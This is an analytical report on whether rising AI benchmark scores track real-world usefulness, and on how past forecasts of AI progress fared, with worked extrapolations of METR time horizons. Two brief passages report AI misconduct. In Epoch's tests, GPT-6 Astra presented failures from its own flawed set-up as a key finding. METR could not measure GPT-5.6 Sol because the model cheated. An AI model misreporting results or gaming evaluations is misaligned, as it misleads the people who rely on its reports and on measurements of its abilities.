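The numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern in the trials. An expert working on familiar code has less time to save, so the same model can help a newcomer and slow the expert down. As models improve, the expert goes from losing time to saving it, so a steady rise in p can look like a sudden reversal.

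A reversal of this kind seems to have happened within about a year. METR repeated its experiment with newer tools from August 2025. In its raw estimates, developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both intervals included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the true gain was probably larger because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to do it without AI. Many also ran several AI agents at once. If someone finishes three tasks in the same hour, each is recorded as taking an hour, so time per task no longer measures how much the person got done. METR now considers the design unreliable and is changing it.

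The two METR trials support the claim that coding models became more useful as their scores rose. The later estimate is too uncertain to show whether usefulness rose as fast as the scores.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Programming allows a more direct comparison because automatic tests and people can judge the same piece of work. On an open-source project, a developer proposes a change as a "pull request", and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the shared code. METR paid four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes to code in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

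Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and didn't reveal the source of any change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7.

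Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke something else, while others worked but were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after criticism. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. OpenAI found that the automatic tests also reject some valid solutions.

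The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance affects the pace of progress only if it grows or shrinks. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When only record-setting models were included, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the scores. Even a slower rise in percentage points wouldn't prove that maintainers were accepting a smaller share of the changes that passed. If they always accepted half of those changes, a rise in test scores from 40% to 60% would raise acceptance from 20% to 30%, which is half as many points but the same proportional gain.

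From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, but many more changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. In this small sample, acceptance rose one model later than the test score.

Later benchmarks build the maintainer's standards into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. For each task, the maintainers listed "blockers", faults that would stop them from merging a change, and weighted lesser criteria such as readability. A solution with any blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

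One task is to add a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the message would be split between two places, and the maintainer had made this a reason to block the change. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set of tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

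Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, it checks whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it elsewhere.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
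| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% may differ from the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. Solutions that clear every blocker still lose marks on lesser points, so the model must have cleared the blockers in at least 45.5% of attempts and probably more. But programs and language models, rather than maintainers, check each solution against the criteria.

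Every model scores lower on the new version because Cognition made it harder, so the drop doesn't measure pace. Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Argon also grew, from 7 points on the old version to 19 on the new one, though the two were close on the ECI that month. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Argon at 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and nearer to the frontier than any Gemini model since February.

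### Whole paid projects

OpenAI's GDPval extends beyond code, with 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations that require products such as reports or spreadsheets. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and compared the models' work with an expert's, without knowing which was which. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best 2025 model in the original study matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons, about three times the rate of the 2024 models. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

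Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found far lower performance at almost the same time. They bought past projects from freelancers, including animations, architectural plans and data analyses, and gave AI agents the client's original brief and files. The 240 projects had taken people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and had cost $633 on average. Human judges compared each result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

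Both benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work, but AI came close to matching experts on GDPval and could complete almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects are longer and involve much more design, audio and video, while GDPval's tasks are closer to the writing and analysis that language models do best. A single figure for how much paid work AI can do therefore depends mostly on which work the researchers picked.

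Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives new results. A version reposted by Human Progress adds the previous record and gives a slightly higher top score of 16.1%.

| Model | Projects completed to a client's standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
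| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

GPT-5, with an ECI score of 150, completed 1.7% of the projects, and Fable 5, with a score of 162.5, completed 15.8%. That is a gain of 2.4 logits over 12.5 ECI points, or about 0.19 per point. Epoch AI's estimated slopes for ordinary benchmarks include 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, so the completion rate for paid projects rose with general capability about as steeply as scores on a typical hard benchmark do. The projects looked out of reach in 2025 because the models were on the flat lower part of the logistic curve, where a higher ECI score adds little to the completion rate.

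The slope is a rough estimate because GPT-5's 1.7% represents four projects, and two more or fewer could put the slope anywhere from 0.16 to 0.25. The newer models also had better scaffolds, which account for an unknown part of the gain.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It graded them against the standards Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

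Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it, and the criteria that the models met may have been the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is ready to hand over. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who didn't check the set-up would have been worse off than with no report.

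By November, newer models led the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks, and none met the employee standard.

### A delay or a narrower measure?

This evidence may mean that usefulness lags behind benchmark scores. On this reading, models first learn to do the parts of a job, and the job becomes worth handing over once they can do all the parts reliably enough. If so, models should complete more of a fixed set of paid projects as general scores rise, and models with similar general scores should be about equally useful. If the slope above holds, a model scoring about 9 ECI points higher than Fable 5 would complete half of the Remote Labor Index.

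The other reading is that benchmarks test a narrower set of abilities than work requires. Their tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, and developers train models for such tasks. On this view, general scores could keep rising while results on real projects level off, and two models with the same general score could differ widely in how useful they are to an employer.

The evidence so far mostly favours a delay between higher scores and more useful work. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold from its launch to Fable 5, developers in METR's studies went from losing time with AI to probably saving it, and code quality improved one model after test scores did. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks that AI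 can already do helps find what it still can't do, but it keeps the average score down and hides some of the catching up.

The failures on Epoch AI's remaining tasks fit either reading, since a model below the required standard fails whether it will reach that standard in a year or never. FrontierCode 2.0 is better evidence for the narrower view. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on that benchmark is far larger than expected from their general scores, so any delay must differ between developers as well as between kinds of work. An ECI gain of 14 points a year therefore can't be converted into a yearly gain in usefulness without specifying the developer and the kind of work.

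Neither reading has been tested on much of what people do at work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to a client, doing physical work, or waiting weeks to see whether the work succeeded, because they had no standard way to score them.

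## How earlier forecasts from these trends turned out

A measured rate of improvement is useful for forecasting only if later models improve at the same rate. Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts of benchmark scores, and many of the target dates have now passed. The forecasts that missed by the most were too low, but some were about right and a few were much too high.

### MATH and MMLU

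In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points too low |
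| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 4 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to rise by 0.7 on the logit scale in the first year, but they rose by 2.6. They had also forecast a MATH score of 52% for June 2025, with a range of about 40% to 60%. Models came within two points of 52% three years early, and by December 2024 o1 had scored 96.4% on the newer 500-problem version of MATH.

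The forecast of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark was too low only because of Minerva, which Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, so the forecast would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. Even without majority voting, Minerva scored far above the forecast.

Weak incentives and a clumsy interface may have made the forecasts worse. Prizes came to about $80 per participant for each benchmark, and Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, gave only about a one in four chance that MATH scores would pass 50.3% by 2026. A jump of this size had happened before on LAMBADA, an older language test, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release.

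The next round of forecasts was more accurate. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored forecasts for June 2023, when the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had registered his own in July 2022, just after Minerva was released. His forecast was slightly too high for MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile, and slightly too low for MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was slightly more accurate than his. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% in July 2022, although Steinhardt thought that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

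Steinhardt had also listed the causes he expected to raise MATH scores. He later attributed the rise of about 18 points mainly to a larger, better-trained model (9 points) and to training it on its own worked solutions (8). He had named most of the causes but forgot that newer models would also train on more data. Naming most of the causes is better evidence of skill than two good percentiles, though he was forecasting only one year ahead and already knew about Minerva.

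### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts in 2022 from 169 people, including experts in AI and other fields and superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities these forecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

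| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were much less surprised. Outcomes given a 25% chance should happen fairly often. The same advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the outcomes were far from independent. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which makes both groups look much worse than they were.

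Minerva's result on the MATH benchmark also surprised the superforecasters. Steinhardt notes that in the opening round, around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 score was 55%. They raised it in the final round, after learning of Minerva's result.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

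On the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. This supports extrapolating measured rates, but only weakly for AI, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

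### Forecasts from computing power

Forecasting a score for a given date requires guessing both how much computing power developers will use and how well a model trained with it will do. David Owen's 2024 study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, tested only how well the second can be predicted. He fitted curves to the scores of models trained with less computing power and used the curves to predict the scores of models trained with about ten times as much. The average error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 points for single tasks in BIG-Bench.

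Averaging over many tasks reduces the error because some tasks improve sooner than expected and others later. But it can't correct for a change that raises scores on most tasks at once, as reasoning training did. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training raised GPQA scores about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have. A forecaster who knew how much compute was used to train o1, but not the method, could have been wrong by about that much.

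### Hindcasts with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI didn't exist in 2024, but Epoch AI later scored older models, which makes it possible to produce a hindcast, a forecast made afterwards using only the earlier data. Five models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set records by the start of September 2024. A least-squares line through their scores rises by 2.3 points a year. The line gives 130 for the day in December 2024 when OpenAI released the full o1, which scored 142.7. It gives 134 for November 2026, but Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

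Other slopes give much better results.

| Basis of the hindcast | Points per year | Value for November 2026 | Points below 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the five records up to September 2024 | 2.3 | 134 | 40 |
| From Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the pace before the 2024 breakpoint | 8 | 149 | 25 |
| From Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the pace after it | 15.5 | 167 | 7 |
| Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, from data of 1 September 2026 | 14 | 168 | 6 |

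The middle two rows start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 and add 2.4 years of progress. At 8 points a year, the forecast is 149 (130 + 8 × 2.4), and at 15.5 points a year, it is 167 (130 + 15.5 × 2.4). The faster slope reduces the shortfall from 25 points to 7, but nobody could have chosen it in 2024, because Epoch AI estimated it from models released up to November 2025. Only the top row relies entirely on models that were already out, and its forecast is by far the least accurate.

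The bottom row is closer to a real forecast, made about two months ahead. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for 12 November 2026 was 164.5 to 174.1, and Fable 5.2 scored almost exactly at the top of it. If the method is sound, about one result in 20 should be above the interval, so this result is only mild evidence that progress had sped up again. Re-estimating the index could also account for a point or two.

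### Forecasts for 2025, including some that were too high

Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench. For OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks, the median forecast was 60%, but the result was 72.6%. The median was also 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

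How accurate the forecasts for FrontierMath were depended on when people answered. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterward gave much higher forecasts.

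AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also describes the combined forecasts for 2025 as about right on benchmarks. They were too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

Some forecasts for 2025 were clearly too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in spring 2025, included a curve on which time horizons double faster and faster. A commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that this curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5, released that August, reached 25 minutes. In April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was still about 1.5 hours.

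*AI 2027* forecast that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. The record was about 75% at that point and had risen only to 80.9% by February 2026. The forecast may have been unachievable regardless of the pace of progress, because the flawed tasks that OpenAI found in the test limit scores to about 84%.

*2025 in AI predictions* lists some bolder predictions. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 2025, but none did. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which the list grades as mostly false. Neither prediction came from a fitted trend, so they are evidence about overconfidence rather than about measured rates of progress.

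### Time horizons in 2026

By 2026, forecasts were again too low. Late in 2025, traders on a play-money market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), gave a 15% chance that a model released by August 2026 would have a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more. They gave a 42% chance that the longest horizon would be less than 8 hours, which would have meant that horizons kept doubling every seven months or more slowly. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

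On 14 January 2026, the longest 50% horizon was about 5 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast that day that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure because recent growth might have been faster. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Her benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high.

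Her forecast may never be scored properly. Her median of 24 hours is beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. In June, METR could not produce a robust estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

The 80% horizon is shorter, so we can still use it to check some forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey asked participants to predict the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 and the date when it would reach 8 hours.

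| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters', with more than seven months of the year left.

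The experts and superforecasters seem to have assumed the long-run trend would continue. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. At the long-run doubling time of 204 days, it would reach 3.6 hours by the end of December, very close to both medians. At a doubling time of 131 days, METR's estimate for 50% horizons since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours. The answers about reaching 8 hours imply a much slower pace than either. Even at 204 days per doubling, Mythos Preview's figure would grow to 8 hours early in 2027.

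### The forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to their 50% horizons:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, came out at 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

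That comparison is biased towards the S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani measured errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons determine the result. A 10% error for GPT-5 is about 14 minutes, while GPT-3's entire horizon was 9 seconds. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and describe the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

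An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the horizons of mid-2025 give a rough value for the ceiling, γ. tdo lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (April), 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 (July) and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (August). A smooth curve through these is at about 1.7 hours in early June, which puts γ near three and a half hours.

One estimate was already above that ceiling when the paper came out. METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this alone didn't rule the ceiling out. Later estimates used METR's larger set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the earlier set. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.4 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost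 exactly that value, and the one for Mythos Preview started at 8.5 hours, so the simple S-curve had failed within a few months.

The paper's second model has two waves of progress:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve over time. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. Because the two multiply, better reasoning adds more hours to a strong base model than to a weak one. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

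Ge, Bastani and Bastani also prove that the product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, then at a falling percentage rate, and levels off after the last midpoint. Each S-curve adds about the same amount to the growth rate until it nears its midpoint, and then stops adding. This alone would lengthen doubling times, whereas METR's got shorter. The two-wave model can produce a speed-up only because reasoning adds nothing until developers introduce it.

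The two-wave forecast is harder to test than the simple curve, because METR stopped giving precise horizons above 16 hours just before the levelling-off was due. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. The ECI, an indirect check, rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November with no sign of levelling off. Some of that rise may come from re-estimating the index, but any plateau would have to be very recent to fit these scores.

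Their warning about extrapolation is still sound. An S-curve is nearly the same as an exponential while it is far below its ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it started on, and at its midpoint it is 50% below. Estimates of a single horizon are often off by a factor of two, so the gap would be hard to see before the midpoint. METR agrees that early data can't locate a ceiling, since small differences in the data produce very different ones, and gives this as a reason not to fit an S-curve at all. But the same data can't rule out a ceiling just ahead. One fitted ceiling turned out to be too low, but there could still be a higher one.

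### How many separate surprises?

The low forecasts of 2021 and 2022 and the hindcast from September 2024 failed because they assumed a slow rate of progress would continue, and developers then introduced new methods, first with Minerva and later with o1. Forecasts made soon after such a change, like Steinhardt's in July 2022 and those for FrontierMath after o3, were much more accurate. The misses of 2026 are harder to attribute to a single new method, though forecasters again relied on a long-run rate when the recent one was faster.

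The forecasts that were too high had less in common. *AI 2027* assumed that growth in time horizons would accelerate much more sharply than it did, while the bold predictions for 2025 weren't based on a measured rate.

The low forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reflect only about three surprises: Minerva, the first reasoning models and the models of 2026. Hypermind, Samotsvety and the tournament's superforecasters all failed to anticipate Minerva. The market, Cotra and the expert survey were all judged against the same few Anthropic models. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, three surprises would all be in the same direction a quarter of the time.

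The record is also selective. People have more reason to write about a forecast that failed badly than one that was roughly right, and contest organisers tend to pick benchmarks with low scores, which leave more room for surprises upwards than downwards. Past misses are therefore a good reason to widen ranges, especially on the high side, but a poor reason to add a fixed correction to every forecast. Raising the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 to make up for earlier misses would have made it less accurate.

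## Using a measured rate in a long-range forecast

According to Costa, turning a measured rate into a dated forecast also requires a target that someone could check, a quantity to extrapolate over (usually time or training compute), and a rule for deciding when a model has reached the target. Forecasters who don't specify these still choose them implicitly, so readers can't see the choices.

METR's 50% time horizon makes a convenient example because the arithmetic is short. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, then

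waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon).

### A worked example from spring 2026

The question of when AI will be able to do a month of skilled work is too vague to settle without a specific event to check for. METR reporting a 50% horizon of 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year, could be that event. The full 2,000 hours can serve as a more distant target.

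The task scale also has to extend to the length being forecast, but none of METR's current tasks takes longer than 30 hours. The forecast therefore assumes that somebody will build and time much longer tasks, and that difficulty will keep rising with length as it did for shorter ones.

In spring 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If we take 16 hours on 15 April as the starting point, a horizon of one work-month is 3.4 doublings away and a horizon of one work-year is 7. METR gives three doubling times for its current suite, depending on how far back the trend goes.

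| Doubling time | Models in the trend | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | All since 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, a spread of 2.7 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, a true horizon of 55 hours would make both dates in the middle row nearly eight months earlier, and one of 8.5 hours would make them four months later. Both dates shift equally because an error in the starting point adds or removes the same number of doublings for each target. An error in the doubling time shifts the later date more, because it adds up with every doubling.

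| Source of uncertainty | Spread in the date for 167 hours | Spread in the date for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon, 8.5 to 55 hours | 12 months | 12 months |
| Doubling time, 89 to 196 days | 12 months | 24 months |

When forecasting when models will complete tasks that take a person a work-month, uncertainty about the starting point matters about as much as uncertainty about the doubling time. For shorter tasks, better measurements of current models would narrow the forecast most. For tasks that take a work-year, uncertainty about the doubling time matters twice as much as uncertainty about the starting point.

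Most of the uncertainty in the doubling time comes from the choice of period. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days, half as wide as the range across the three periods. More precise measurements of past models would therefore improve a forecast less than knowing which past period the next few years will resemble.

The required success rate can move the forecast date as much as the doubling time does. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so an 80% horizon of 167 hours was 5.8 doublings away. At 131 days per doubling, that moves the date from July 2027 to May 2028. With METR's formula and a slope of 0.6, a 99% horizon would reach any given length 7.7 doublings after the 50% horizon, or nearly three years later. That estimate depends on the far end of a fitted curve, where it is least reliable.

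### When the pace changes along the way

So far the doubling time has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. For n doublings,

waiting time = 131 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 days.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the work-month arrives 50 days earlier than it would with a constant doubling time, and the work-year arrives almost eight months earlier, in February 2028. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the work-month arrives eight weeks later, and the work-year slips to September 2029. A twofold error in one measured horizon shifts a date by 131 days, so even when models reached the work-month, it would be hard to tell which path they were on, although the two paths reach the work-year a year and a half apart.

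Because the formula assumes each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total time never exceeds 1,310 days, however many doublings there are. The formula therefore predicts an infinite horizon by November 2029. Such a curve can be useful over a few doublings, but its distant dates follow mostly from the assumed 10%.

The last step is to turn the separate dates into a distribution. One simple way is to assign a 10% chance to an average doubling time below 89 days and a 10% chance to one above 196 days, and to assume a bell-shaped error in the logarithm of the starting horizon. The median dates are then those in the middle row of the first table. The 80% range is roughly January 2027 to March 2028 for the work-month and December 2027 to January 2030 for the work-year. The 10% figures are judgements, and past forecasts of AI scores missed often enough to justify somewhat wider ranges.

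Ho and colleagues reached a similar date for the work-year by another route. They extended their capability scale at 0.55 units a year to about 4.4 units in October 2028 and converted scores to horizons with

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

If the formula's output is in minutes, a score of 4.4 converts to about 1,900 hours. The paper reports the forecast as 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. It apparently counts all 168 hours in each week, which makes 17 weeks about 2,900 hours. With 40-hour weeks, the forecast would be 680 hours, about two doublings lower. The agreement with the middle row is only weak support, because the paper fitted the conversion to METR's own horizons.

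### What produced the rate

A trend line treats progress as something that comes with time. But developers produced it by using more computing power for training, finding better training methods and letting models compute for longer on each answer. Ho and colleagues separated the first two with

C = k · ln F + b,

where C is capability and F is training compute. The constant k is how much capability rises with ln F, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data.

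The first step is to estimate k, which measures the effect of extra compute by itself, from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Three families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or a little over eight months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

They then subtracted k · ln F from each frontier model's capability and found that the remainder, b, had risen by 0.297 a year. A developer could use that gain to train an equally capable model with less compute, reducing the amount needed by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

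| Model family used to estimate k | k | Yearly reduction in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A factor of 1 would mean no algorithmic progress, so the full range of 1 to 50 shows little more than the direction of change. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

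They describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. In METR's later *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes a fivefold yearly gain as of January 2026. He calls his inputs educated guesses, so the figure is hardly a new measurement.

The size of the gain may also depend on the scale of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% on a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Part of the apparent gain from better algorithms would then come from more compute. The formula does not allow for this, because it uses the same k for every model. Davidson guesses that the effect on AI companies' own estimates is small, because they probably measure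 their algorithms every few months, before the scale has changed much.

The formula has no term for the compute used per answer, so gains from longer reasoning, which can be large, count as better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training was worth a ninefold increase in training compute, which is more than a year of progress at a sixfold annual rate. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning.

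### Why limits on computing would bend the line

Since capability rises with the logarithm of compute, steady gains in capability require compute to multiply every year. If the frontier gains 0.55 units a year and better algorithms contribute about 0.30 of that, training compute has to grow about 4.5-fold a year to provide the rest. Over five years, compute would grow more than 1,800-fold. Limits on chip production, electricity or money could each stop that growth.

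If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, its contribution would fall from 0.25 units to 0.07, and the total would fall to about 0.37. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 125 days to 188, close to METR's long-run figure. Slower growth in compute could therefore bring back roughly the older pace even if algorithms kept improving as fast. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

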